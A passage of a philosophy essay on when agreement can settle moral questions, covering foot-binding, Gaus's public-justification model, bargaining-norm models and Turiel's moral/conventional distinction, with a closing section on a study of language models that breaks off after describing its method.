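Klosko's objection is the less serious of the two for the theory as an account of conventional value questions, because a weak duty is about what one would expect for shoes, queues and table manners. Nieswandt's question about why sharing matters is harder to answer.

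### Harmful customs

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke and the girls were crippled for life. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the custom had the structure of a convention. Families believed that a daughter with natural feet would not find a good husband, so each kept binding as long as the others did, although all would have been better off if all had stopped. From the late nineteenth century, reformers founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Within about a generation, the practice had largely ended.

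Foot-binding is a test for any claim that a shared practice can make an answer right, because it was widely shared and each family had a strong reason to go along with it. The first account supports foot-binding only if one leaves out the principle that parents should not maim their children. Without that principle, the argument is that parents should secure their daughters' future, and the men here marry only women with bound feet, so parents here should bind their daughters' feet. A very poor family might weigh both principles and still see no better course for its daughter. This would show that the custom had trapped the family, which is a reason to end the custom, not to count it as acceptable. The reformers saw that the important choice was between practices, and that families had to make it together.

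The third premise of determinatio excludes foot-binding, because authority and custom can only choose among reasonable ways of caring for a child, and foot-binding is not one. Aquinas held that unjust laws are "acts of violence rather than laws". Gilbert's theory has more trouble with this case. If the families in a village were jointly committed to the custom, a mother who refused to bind her daughter's feet broke an obligation to her neighbours, even though she was morally right to break it. Joint commitment can therefore explain why the neighbours felt entitled to complain, but it cannot make their answer right.

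Valentini has two conditions, authenticity and permissibility, that might exclude foot-binding. In discussing authenticity, Valentini mentions South Asian women who support rules that put their husbands' and sons' nutritional needs before their own, and notes that several writers attribute this support to coercion. But authenticity does not reliably exclude foot-binding, because a mother whose own feet had been bound might have believed in the custom on reflection and without being threatened. Permissibility does reliably exclude it, but that condition comes from outside the theory. Nieswandt makes this point about Valentini's example of an apprentice baker who refuses on racist grounds to serve some customers. The master baker may overrule the apprentice because people are equals, and respect for the apprentice's commitments contributes nothing to that conclusion.

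A prior principle, a determinatio and a duty of respect can each give a shared practice some authority, but only if the practice is acceptable by a moral standard that doesn't depend on it. The more practices meet that standard, the more is left for agreement to decide.

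## Choosing among several acceptable moral rules

Drivers hardly care which side of the road they use, so they lose little by letting agreement decide. People do care about moral rules, and they disagree about which are best. The American philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) that agreement can still settle many moral questions. He modelled them as impure coordination problems, like that of the two diners who prefer different restaurants. In *Why the Conventionalist Needs the Social Contract (and Vice Versa)* (2013), he observed that even scholars who value social norms are reluctant to say that the norms concern real morality. Gaus thought that social norms can concern real morality if everyone subject to them has reason to accept them.

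### What everyone could accept

Gaus wrote about social morality, the rules that let people live together and that they demand of one another. If I tell a neighbour that he must keep his promise, I claim authority over him. Gaus asked how anyone can have that authority over a free and equal person who may, after careful thought, hold quite different views about justice. Under his principle of public justification, a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason to accept it.

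To work out what people have reason to accept, Gaus imagined a group he called Members of the Public. Each member represents an actual person and reasons from that person's values, including religious ones, but somewhat better than that person does. Unlike Rawls's imagined choosers, they know who they are. Gaus limited what they may propose, as Matthew Lister (2011) explains in a review of *The Order of Public Reason*. A rule must be general and learnable, and it may not threaten anyone's bodily safety, basic liberties or control over the resources a person needs to live. Nobody may back a rule only because she knows it will privilege her.

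Suppose three neighbours, Rosa, Karim and Joan, need a rule about lost property. They have four proposals. Under Finder, people hand in what they find, and the finder gets it if nobody claims it within a year. Under Charity, it goes to charity after the year, and under Destroy, the police destroy it. Under Keep, whoever finds a thing owns it at once. The neighbours rank the proposals like this:

| | Rosa | Karim | Joan |
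|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Finder | Charity | Keep |
| | Charity | Finder | Finder |
| | Destroy | Destroy | Charity |
| | No rule | No rule | Destroy |
| **Worst** | Keep | Keep | No rule |

Gaus's procedure then runs:

1. Each person compares the proposals two at a time and ranks them, along with having no rule.
2. Strike out any rule that someone ranks below having no rule. Keep goes, and Rosa's objection alone would have been enough.
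3. Strike out any rule that everyone ranks below some other rule. Destroy goes, because all three prefer Charity.
4. The rules left over are Finder and Charity.

Gaus called the result the optimal eligible set, or the eligible set for short. The order in which one strikes out rules does not affect it. If everyone prefers Charity to Destroy, for example, anyone who ranks Charity below having no rule also ranks Destroy below having no rule.

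Having no rule means that people do as they think best and nobody has standing to demand anything else. Gaus made this the default, so that a rule needs justifying and its absence does not. One person's ranking can therefore leave the group with no acceptable rule. If Joan ranked everything but Keep below having no rule, no rule about lost property would have authority over the three of them. Whether this default is fair depends on the issue. Gaus held in an earlier book that once someone has shown that an act harms others, the person who wants to do it must justify it. Steffen Ganghof, a political scientist, uses this against him in *Does public reason require supermajoritarian democracy?* (2012). A person whom others are harming has little reason to treat the absence of a rule as neutral.

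Critics also asked Gaus what happens when a single objector is a fanatic whose values give him no reason to accept any decent rule. In Cato Unbound's *Moral Equilibria* (2011), Gaus replied that such a person, whom he called a Complete Alien, can veto only his own inclusion. Everybody else may still have rules among themselves and protect themselves against him, but they can't claim moral authority over him.

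Gaus thought this followed from the nature of resentment. He took from the British philosopher P.F. Strawson the idea that resentment responds to another person's ill will. If I resent a woman for breaking a rule, I must suppose that she could have seen for herself that she ought to keep it. If she couldn't have, she has made a mistake or has values I can't appeal to, but she hasn't shown contempt for me. Elvio Baccarini offered the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels as a counterexample, since we blame Goebbels whether or not his own values gave him any reason to act differently. Gaus (2013), in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, doubted that Goebbels's values gave him no such reason. If they gave him none, Gaus said, he was a disaster for mankind whom others should have locked up, but not someone they could hold morally responsible. Many readers will still resent Goebbels even in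 that case, and for them acceptance by everyone can't be a condition of all moral blame. It could still be a condition for rules like the one about lost property, where the people who disagree are reasonable.

### Nine people and two rules

Finder and Charity both remain acceptable, and the three rankings don't settle which to adopt. Gaus argued that nobody has to choose, because people can converge on one of the rules without any procedure they have all accepted, much as Hume's rowers converge on a stroke. He called his model of this the Kantian coordination game.

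Take nine people, A to I, and two eligible rules, M1 and M2. Each person gives each rule a weight, which reflects how good it is by her own standards:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| **M2** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A person's benefit from following a rule is its weight multiplied by the number of *other* people who follow it, so a rule that nobody else follows is worth nothing to her, however much she admires it.

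In round one, people simply follow the rule they prefer. A, B, C and D choose M2, and F, G, H and I choose M1. E gives both the same weight, so E tosses a coin, which comes up M2. Five people now follow M2 and four follow M1, and everyone reconsiders. The next table gives what each of the M1 people would get by staying, and then by switching:

| Round | On M2 | On M1 | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
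| **2** | A to E | F to I | 21 or 25 | 24 or 20 | 27 or 15 | 30 or 10 |
| **3** | A to F | G to I | | 16 or 24 | 18 or 18 | 20 or 12 |
| **4** | A to G | H and I | | | 9 or 21 | 10 or 14 |

In round two, F has three companions on M1, worth 3 × 7 = 21. Switching to M2 would give F five companions on a rule F likes less, worth 5 × 5 = 25, so F switches. The others on M1 stay. E would get 24 either way and has no reason to move. In round three, G compares 2 × 8 = 16 with 6 × 4 = 24 and also switches. H would get 18 either way, and person I still does better on M1. But G's departure leaves H and I with only each other, and both switch in round four. All nine people now follow M2, and anyone who switched to M1 alone would get nothing.

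Economists call this mechanism increasing returns. The more people follow a rule, the more it is worth to each of them and the more it attracts others. G would not have switched in round two but did in round three, because F's switch had added a follower to one rule and removed one from the other. G's opinion of the rules had not changed.

The result is also path dependent, meaning that it depends on what happened early on. If E's coin had come up M1, D would have compared 21 with 25 and left M2, C would have followed D, and then A and B would have switched too. The group as a whole does equally well under either rule, with a total of 432, compared with 262 when it was split five to four. But A gets 80 under M2 and would have got 16 under M1, while for I these figures are reversed.

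Persons H and I have done worse than in round one, with H falling from 27 to 24 and I from 30 to 16. Each made the best choice available at every point, but the others' choices removed the better options. Membership in the eligible set guarantees only that a rule is better for each person than having none. Convergence on one rule can still leave some people worse off than they were when two rules were in use.

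Once everyone is on M2, a few dissenters cannot easily bring M1 back. If F, G, H and I all returned to it together, F would again compare 21 with 25 and leave. They would need E as well, because with five people on M1, the others would switch from M2 to M1.

### Why the rule that won has authority

Gaus's moral claim is that M2 now binds all nine. According to Gaus's *Précis* of the book, no rule in the optimal eligible set is better than another from an impartial point of view, but the one on which people converge becomes the only one that is publicly justified. A may demand that I keep it, because I has reason to comply by I's own standards. In *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, Gaus gave three conditions for the truth of the claim that people in some society have a moral duty:

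1. The society has an actual social rule that imposes the duty.
2. The rule has the features of a moral rule, such as being general and public.
3. Every member of the society can endorse the rule.

Giulia Bistagnino found it puzzling that Gaus required a binding moral rule to be both endorsable by everyone and actually followed. If a rule is moral because everyone can endorse it, it seems irrelevant whether anyone follows it, and if what counts is that people follow it, it is not clear what makes it moral. Gaus replied that the binding rules are the ones people follow that everyone can also endorse. He compared an acceptable rule that nobody has adopted to a blueprint, which may be excellent but cannot do the work of the finished machine. He added that if being endorsable were enough, people would have conflicting duties. For example, someone who found an unclaimed umbrella would have to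 give it to charity and would also be entitled to keep it.

This reply works for matters on which people need a single answer. It is harder to accept where a society has no rule on something grave. Suppose a society has never recognized a right not to be tortured. On Gaus's account, its members do not yet have that moral right in the strict sense, although others can call the society defective and even unjust, and its members ought to work towards a rule. Someone who believes that the victims already have the right will object that the account fits lost property better than torture. That objection limits the matters that acceptance can settle, but it leaves the eligible set intact.

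The account resembles determinatio, but where Aquinas and Finnis asked whether a rule was reasonable, Gaus asked whether each person's own standards support it.

### When two groups settle on different rules

The nine people settle on one rule because their opinions differ gradually from one person to the next. Suppose instead that A to E all give M2 a weight of 10 and M1 a weight of 2, and that F to I do the opposite. After round one, F compares 3 × 10 = 30 for M1 with 5 × 2 = 10 for M2 and stays with M1. A compares 40 for M2 with 8 for M1 and stays with M2. Nobody switches, so the society permanently has two rules. The same can happen with milder opinions if people deal mainly with their own side, since a person's companions are only those she deals with.

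If everyone in this divided society moved to M2, the total would rise from 320 to 464, but F, G, H and I would each fall from 30 to 16, so they would have good reason to refuse. On Gaus's account, M2 then has authority within one group and M1 within the other. When A and F meet, neither can accuse the other of breaking a shared rule unless the two groups have also settled on a rule for dealing with each other.

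Gaus came to think that this sort of division was more common than his book had allowed. According to PPE Society's memorial essay *Jerry Gaus*, by the end of his career he worried that people also disagree about how much they value living under shared rules, and about whom they want to share them with. The game leaves out these differences, because all nine people value an extra companion in the same way. Suppose that for H and I one companion is as good as eight. In round four H would compare 9 with 3 and I would compare 10 with 2, so both would keep M1 while the other seven followed M2. In *Self-organizing moral systems*, Gaus criticized the social contract tradition for assuming a single controversial answer to how much people ought to reconcile their judgements of justice. The same doubt applies to the eligible set. Someone who places little value on agreement will rank more rules below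 having no rule, and the set will shrink.

### Rules that come from accident or power

A coin toss is a harmless way to choose between two acceptable rules, but actual rules often arise in worse ways. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor's *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (2022) surveys models of how this happens. In these models, two people divide something worth 10, and each asks for 3, 5 or 7. If their demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. People copy whoever does well.

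In a single population, everyone usually ends up asking for 5. That is the only demand that works perfectly when all make it. The other stable outcome is a wasteful mixture of people who ask for 3 and people who ask for 7. (O'Connor describes the modest ones as the majority there, but with these payoffs they make up three in seven. Asking for 3 always brings 3, and asking for 7 brings an average of 3 when three partners in seven are modest.)

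Suppose the population is divided into greens and yellows, who differ only in their label, and people can make one demand within their group and another outside it. Three outcomes between the groups are stable: both ask for 5, the greens ask for 7 and the yellows for 3, or the reverse. If greens always ask yellows for 7, a yellow who asks for 5 gets nothing, so yellows learn to ask for 3. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. In an early model by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young, the groups settled most often on the equal split but also regularly on the unequal ones.

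Inequality of power makes an unequal split more likely. Suppose that greens get 2 even when bargaining fails. They then lose little by demanding too much, so they are slow to moderate their demands, and the yellows adapt first. Group size can have a similar effect. If one person in ten is yellow and people meet at random, nine out of ten of a yellow's encounters are with greens, while only one in ten of a green's is with a yellow. Yellows therefore learn faster, and they often learn the safe demand of 3 first, which greens then learn to exploit. Theorists call the slower side's advantage the Red King effect. It sometimes helps the weaker party. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models norms for author order on scientific papers, where senior researchers have more to lose when a collaboration fails. They adapt faster and give way, so the norm can end up favouring their juniors. The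 speed of learning has no bearing on what either side deserves in any of these cases.

Gaus's procedure doesn't clearly exclude such rules. Suppose the 7–3 split is proposed as a rule, and both sides get nothing without a rule. Yellows prefer 3 to nothing, so their payoffs give them no reason to rank the split below having no rule. Greens prefer it to the equal split, so it is not a rule that everyone ranks below another. Both splits therefore remain acceptable. If yellows could get 4 without a rule, they would reject the 7–3 split. The people who would do worst without a rule therefore have the weakest veto, although they may need it most.

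Gaus's theory can still exclude the rule in two ways. A yellow may find it so demeaning that she would rather have no rule at all, and the theory takes account of her values as well as her payoff. And being green is not by itself an acceptable reason for a green to support the rule. This ban on arguing from privilege works better against rules that mention greens and yellows than against neutrally worded rules that happen to suit one side, such as a rule that whoever earns the household's wages decides how to spend them, in a society where men do nearly all the paid work.

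According to Ganghof, Gaus readily admitted that the powerful had simply imposed many current moral rules. But Gaus denied that a rule must have come about fairly to bind anyone. He also rejected what he called meta-fairness, the demand that the outcomes of social evolution somehow satisfy everyone's standards fairly. Under that demand, someone like person I, who got 16 where person A got 80, could ask for some other rule to favor them. For Gaus, a rule has authority if people have reason to accept it now, however they came to it.

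He was surely right that a bad origin does not by itself cancel a rule, since otherwise few rules would be left. But as with the possession rule in Hawk-Dove, a rule's survival is weak evidence that people find it acceptable. Yellows keep asking for 3 only because none of them can do better by changing alone. O'Connor concludes that moral education by itself will probably change little, and that change requires many people to act differently together or a shift in the balance of power. Gaus agreed that people can become stuck with a bad rule. He wrote in the *Précis* that a state's use of force can quickly move a society away from an oppressive convention, but warned that force can as easily move the society to a convention that nobody has justified.

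### Voting instead

Ganghof thinks a fair vote is a better way to choose. If everyone prefers every rule in the eligible set to having no rule, a majority that picks one of them imposes nothing that the minority has reason to reject. The rules are also equally well justified, so the procedure should not favour any of them. Ganghof concludes that each person's vote should count the same and that a simple majority, or some equally neutral method, should decide.

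In *Justificatory Liberalism* (1996), Gaus also relied on democracy as an umpire, but he wanted more than a simple majority to pass a law. He argued that a bad law coerces people, while the failure to pass a good one does not. Ganghof replies that it is enforcing a law that coerces people, not voting for it. An old law that should never have passed coerces people as long as it stays in force, and requiring a large majority makes it harder to repeal. A law that cut a tax from 80 per cent to 20 would also need a large majority.

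By 2011 Gaus had a different objection to relying on a vote, which was that there are many ways of voting and people can reasonably disagree about which to use. Anyone who could choose the method could choose the winner, because the same rankings can produce different results. Suppose nine people are voting on rules X, Y and Z. Four rank them X, Z, Y; three rank them Y, Z, X; and two rank them Z, Y, X. If the rule with the most first places wins, X wins with four. If the rule with the fewest first places drops out and the other two go to a second round, Y beats X by five to four. If the rules are compared in pairs, Z beats X by five to four and Y by six to three.

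Matthew Lister thinks this objection undermines itself. Gaus allows people to converge on a moral rule without first justifying the process that led them there. They could equally well converge on a voting method, provided each of them prefers it to having no method, and it would then have the same authority as any other rule established in this way. Lister seems right. Gaus came close to making the same point when he argued that history selects among the acceptable kinds of democracy.

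If a voting method can gain authority in this way, people can have both evolved rules and votes. Ganghof suggests that people may accept rules with an unfair history partly because they have a fair way of changing them. In the nine-person game, a majority vote between M1 and M2 would split four to four and leave the decision to E, as the coin toss did, but person I would have had the same say as everyone else and could try again. Without such a procedure, Ganghof adds, some people might reject a rule because of how the powerful had established it, and the eligible set would be smaller. However, people must have a real chance to change the rule. Ganghof points out that Germany's parliamentary parties, which represented almost all voters, agreed to reduce the second chamber's veto power, but the states' power to veto constitutional changes prevented far-reaching reform.

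Neither voting nor convergence helps when people disagree about which rules are in the eligible set. Andrew Lister (2011), in an Oxford working paper, argues that reasonable people will disagree about this too, because they disagree about which moral views are reasonable and how to measure coercion. He concludes that public justification can be an ideal to aim for but not a threshold that a law must pass before it has authority. Gaus replied to a similar worry in *Moral Equilibria*, saying that the exact position of the line is not the fundamental issue because sensible people with opposing views of justice will remain inside wherever one draws it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to people in an actual dispute. Gaus's own example was the health plan that the Clinton administration proposed in the 1990s. Many opponents denied that there was a crisis that called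 for a law, which amounts to ranking the plan below no law at all. They and the plan's supporters disagreed about whether it was an acceptable option.

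## How to tell a conventional question from one with an answer already

Agreement can settle a question only if the question has several acceptable answers, and people often disagree about whether a particular question does. Psychologists have studied how people decide this, starting with children too young to read. The best-known experiments are those the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s.

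### Hitting and pyjamas

Turiel had studied under Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that children up to about six think an act is wrong because adults punish it. If so, a small child sees no difference in kind between hitting someone and wearing the wrong clothes. Turiel suspected that children see the difference early. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains, he borrowed two ideas from philosophers, that moral duties hold everywhere and that no institution can cancel them, and turned them into questions a child could answer. An interviewer tells a short story in which one child hits another, or a child wears pyjamas to school, and then asks:

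1. Is it wrong?
2. Would it still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Would it be wrong at another school, or in another country?
4. Why is it wrong?

Turiel counts a child's judgement as moral if the child says that hitting is wrong, would be wrong even with the teacher's permission and is wrong elsewhere too. He counts it as conventional if the child says that wearing pyjamas is wrong here but fine where the teacher allows it. Most children gave both patterns of answers by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. They usually explained that hitting hurts, but mentioned rules, other people's expectations or getting into trouble when they explained breaches like wearing pyjamas. The philosopher David Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, retells Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school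 that allowed it, because of the harm. The boy also said that a child could go naked at school on warm days if the rules allowed it.

Turiel's "convention" is broader than Lewis's. His examples include chewing gum in class and calling a teacher by her first name. A ban on gum hardly solves a coordination problem, since a pupil can enjoy gum whether or not anyone else is chewing. A child who says the teacher could lift the ban may be thinking of it as the teacher's order. So Turiel's questions separate rules that someone can change from rules that nobody can, and only some changeable rules answer a conventional value question.

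### Widows, flags and dead chickens

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that people everywhere divide rules as Turiel's subjects did. His *Culture and moral development* (2012, first published in 1987) describes interviews that he and two colleagues conducted with children and adults from Brahmin and "Untouchable" families in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, and from Christian and Jewish families near the University of Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. The Indians also condemned a widow who eats fish two or three times a week, and an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. They considered these acts wrong everywhere, rather than breaches of local custom, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with them.

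Turiel and two colleagues replied that the groups disagreed about the facts. People in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish would arouse the widow and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. Anyone who believed these things would think the acts harmed someone.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then looked for acts that offend people but have no victim. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, report interviews with 360 people in Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil and in Philadelphia. Half were adults and half were children of ten to twelve, and each half contained equal numbers of richer and poorer people. In one story a woman cuts up her old national flag for cleaning rags. In others a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a man has sex with a dead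 chicken before cooking it. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, and in 87 per cent of the adults' answers there was no victim other than the person who did it. They also asked about two countries, one where people often do such a thing and one where they never do. The table gives the percentage of adults who said that one of the two customs was bad:

| | Recife, poorer | Recife, richer | Porto Alegre, poorer | Porto Alegre, richer | Philadelphia, poorer | Philadelphia, richer |
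|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pushing a boy off a swing** | 83 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 87 | 67 |
| **Breaking a school's uniform rule** | 40 | 14 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| **Five offensive but harmless acts, average** | 70 | 26 | 64 | 29 | 63 | 14 |

Class made more difference than city. The richer adults were university students, and the poorer ones included maids, gardeners and people the interviewers stopped outside a McDonald's. The gap between classes remained when the researchers counted only the cases in which someone said the act hurt nobody but would bother them to see.

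The top row is a reason to be cautious about the rest. When the act was pushing a boy off a swing, half the students in Recife would not call either custom bad, perhaps because they were reluctant to criticize foreigners. Haidt's team also replaced Turiel's question about authority with one about whether someone should stop or punish the act. Turiel's school rejects the replacement because people punish breaches of convention as well as moral ones. Two more recent studies by Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues kept closer to Turiel's questions, and many participants still gave the moral pattern of answers for acts they called harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the flag.

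Other researchers argue that harm plays a central role. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that Americans judge a dinner guest who spits in his own water glass before drinking from it much as they judge a child who hits. He attributed this to disgust. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly, 71 per cent said it did, and these people were more likely than the rest to say that it would be wrong even with the host's permission. Royzman et al. (2011) use the term "socially transcendent" for wrongs that people regard as independent of local rules.

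Royzman and two co-authors later proposed that some people find it hard to imagine a rule being different. Participants who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had collectively decided to allow it. The researchers speculated that this explains Haidt's gap between rich and poor, but they did not compare rich and poor people, so there is little reason to accept the explanation yet.

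### Whipping, spanking and commando training

Shweder and Haidt had asked whether harmless acts can seem morally wrong. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked whether harmful acts always do. They observed that researchers had used playground harms, such as hair-pulling, even when questioning imprisoned murderers. Through a website called the Four Minute Morality Survey they collected answers from 1,635 adults, each of whom read two versions of one story out of nine. In one story, a sergeant who trains American commandos threatens and beats them during mock interrogations, leaving bruises that last a week or more. In one version the Pentagon has forbidden this, and in the other it has not and his superiors approve. The table gives the percentage who said the act was OK, for all six stories about authority:

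| | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Abuse in commando training** | 58 | 9 |
| **Hitting** | 52 | 14 |
| **Spanking a disruptive pupil** | 44 | 5 |
| **Whipping a sailor** | 22 | 6 |
| **Abusing a prisoner** | 15 | 1 |
| **Pulling hair** | 14 | 4 |

People's judgements also depended on time and place. Many thought it was OK for an officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. Eleven per cent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues concluded that harm does not reliably produce the moral pattern.

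The figures support a narrower conclusion. More than three quarters of participants thought it wrong to whip a sailor, abuse a prisoner or pull hair even when nobody had forbidden it. Where permission made a large difference to the answers, it may have done so by changing the circumstances. A commando who volunteers for a course knows roughly what the course allows. If a sergeant beats him after the Pentagon has banned it, the sergeant is disobeying the ban and doing something the commando never accepted. So a participant could think it wrong everywhere to hurt people without their consent and still answer differently in the two versions. In most of the stories, the order in which people read the versions also affected their answers.

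Paulo Sousa and two colleagues criticized the argument, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Cross-cultural research on children partly supports each side. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but they differ about force that an authority has ordered.

### What a judgement rests on

All these experiments study how people judge, and a person can be sincere, consistent and mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher William Frankena's distinction between two meanings of "moral judgement". "Moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral", in which case the judgement is correct, or it can mean "not merely legal, aesthetic or prudential", in which case the judgement may be badly wrong. Turiel's questions can identify at most the second type. The encyclopedia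 notes that some of his colleagues show that a judgement is moral in this sense, then write as if they had shown it to be true. The people of Bhubaneswar made a moral judgement about the son's haircut, but that doesn't establish that the haircut harmed his father's soul.

Sackris doubts that moral judgement is a distinct kind of mental act. He thinks the importance people give a norm depends more on the context in which they consider it than on what it is about. He may be right about the psychology, but the correct side of the road would still depend on what other drivers do, and the wrongness of hitting a child for fun would not depend on what other people do.

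Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011) looks for the difference between moral and conventional judgements in people's justifications, and rejects two familiar accounts. On the Form View, moral judgements have a special logical form, such as applying to everyone. On the Content View, they have a special subject, such as respect for persons. A 1993 study in Turiel's tradition is a hard case for the Form View, because Orthodox Jewish children thought that no authority could cancel certain religious rules but did not extend those rules to everyone. The Content View has trouble because two people can make a judgement with the same content for different reasons. One person may think that we must stand when an elderly guest enters because the guest deserves respect, and another because that is what our family does.

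On Southwood's account, the Grounds View, a conventional judgement rests at least partly on a social practice, while a moral one does not. As W. A. Edmundson explains in his review of the paper for the law journal Jotwell, a practice does not count as a ground if it merely creates the circumstances in which a principle applies. So a driver who keeps left only to avoid endangering people makes a moral judgement, while the Oxford don with his port makes a conventional one. Edmundson wonders about a don who appeals only to some general value that the custom expresses. Southwood answers that this overlooks the fact that the practices are *ours* and that we are attached to them.

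As Edmundson notes, Southwood is classifying acts of judging. His account therefore describes well what people are doing when they invoke custom, but it cannot show whether they are entitled to invoke it. A South Carolina planter who defended slavery as the custom of the country was making a conventional judgement in Southwood's sense, even though whether one may own people was not a conventional question.

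### Five questions

To find out whether agreement can settle a matter, one has to examine the matter itself:

1. *Would another answer have been as good if everyone had shared it?* For a conventional question, yes.
2. *Does someone who acts on a different answer alone lose the point of acting?* Again yes.
3. *Does anyone keep a just complaint after people have agreed?* No. "Anyone" includes people whom nobody consulted.
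4. *Do the people concerned want different answers?* They may or may not. If they do, they face an impure coordination problem, and it matters whether they choose fairly.
5. *Could a discovery show that the shared answer is mistaken?* No, except a discovery about what people actually do.

Applied to four cases, the questions give these results:

| | Driving side | Funeral dress | Age of majority | Slavery |
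|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Another answer as good?** | Yes | Yes | Within a range | No |
| **Acting alone loses the point?** | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| **Just complaint remains?** | No | Sometimes | Not within the range | Yes |
| **Parties want different answers?** | Hardly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| **Discovery could show a mistake?** | No | No | In part | Yes |

Which side of the road to drive on is the clearest case, but even here the fifth question needs care, because a discovery can give a country a reason to change a convention without giving drivers a reason to break it. Suppose researchers found that people crash less often when they drive on the left. Countries that drive on the right would then have a reason to consider switching, as Sweden did for other reasons. But a single driver who moved to the left because of the research would endanger other people.

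Black is usual at funerals in much of Europe and white in much of India, and either can express respect. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) uses a T-shirt at a funeral as its example of a conventional wrong and punching a boy in the face as its example of a moral one. Turiel thought such cases were less simple. Haidt and colleagues report his point that a bikini at a funeral hurts the mourners. That harm depends on custom, since nobody would be hurt if mourners there had always worn bikinis. Hurting the bereaved for no good reason is wrong whatever people accept, but custom determines which clothes hurt them. The third question can still reveal a complaint. Victorian etiquette expected a widow to wear mourning for two years or more and a widower for a few months, so a widow could accept black as the colour of mourning and fairly object to the difference.

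The age of majority, at which the law begins to treat a person as an adult, is only partly a matter of convention. Whatever people accept, children need protection from contracts they can't understand, and adults are entitled to make their own. But acceptance settles where to draw the line between them. Britain moved it from 21 to 18 in 1970. *Limited Conventions about Morals* (Ferreira, 2017) describes conventions like this one, which specify how to put a principle into practice.

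Suppose 45 per cent of seventeen-year-olds and 55 per cent of eighteen-year-olds can judge a contract well. For every 100 seventeen-year-olds, lowering the age for signing contracts from 18 to 17 would stop the law wrongly excluding 45 but leave 55 unprotected, a net increase of ten mistakes. Raising it to 19 would wrongly exclude 55 of every 100 eighteen-year-olds and protect 45, which also adds ten. If both mistakes are equally bad, 18 is therefore slightly better than either alternative. But if leaving an unready person unprotected is twice as bad as excluding a ready one, moving to 19 does 55 units of harm and prevents 90, so 19 is better. People who weigh the two mistakes differently will want different ages, and counting mistakes can't show which weights are correct. The range of reasonable ages is still limited. If only 2 per cent of ten-year-olds were ready, letting them sign contracts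 would make sense only to someone who thought excluding a ready child was at least 49 times as bad as failing to protect an unready one. A discovery about how judgement develops could also move the range, which is why the fifth question gets a mixed answer.

An unusually mature seventeen-year-old may feel wronged by an age limit of 18. She has a reason to want exceptions, but a limit of 17 would treat some mature sixteen-year-olds the same way. Since someone could make her complaint about any age limit, it is not an objection to 18 in particular.

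Slavery fails the test, although it can look like a convention to a planter. If he freed his slaves while his neighbours kept theirs, they might undersell and ruin him, so he would have a reason to wait for them, as the families who bound their daughters' feet had. But the people he freed would benefit even if he acted alone, because they would be free whatever the neighbours did. They also had a just complaint that no agreement among planters could remove. Aristotle's defence of slavery rested on a false factual claim, that some people are slaves by nature. In Haidt's study, almost every child readily agreed during a warm-up exercise that slavery was a bad custom.

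### Where the test gives unclear results

People can apply the test correctly and still reach different answers because they disagree about the facts. If the son's chicken dinner deprives his father of salvation, the father has a just complaint and the matter is not conventional. Otherwise, the rule may be a convention, like wearing black. The five questions show that the dispute is about what happens to the dead, but they cannot resolve it.

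The third question depends on a moral view about which complaints are just. A defender of slavery could answer it by denying that enslaved people have any just complaints. The test doesn't refute him, but he can no longer defend slavery as simply the local custom, because he has to argue that the people he owns have no claims against him.

Whether a question is conventional also depends on how it is worded. "When should people be able to sign contracts?" is partly conventional, "Should we say 18 or 19?" is almost entirely so, and "May we hold a six-year-old to a loan?" is not conventional at all. The best approach is to divide a mixed question until each part is clearly one kind or the other. This will not always work, because arbitrariness comes in degrees and people will disagree about where the acceptable range ends.

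### Do language models draw the distinction?

No published study seems to have put Turiel's own questions to language models, but researchers have studied the matter indirectly. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one describing better conduct than the other. The difference was moral in some pairs and a matter of prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence in others. Five people who did not know the categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 of them.

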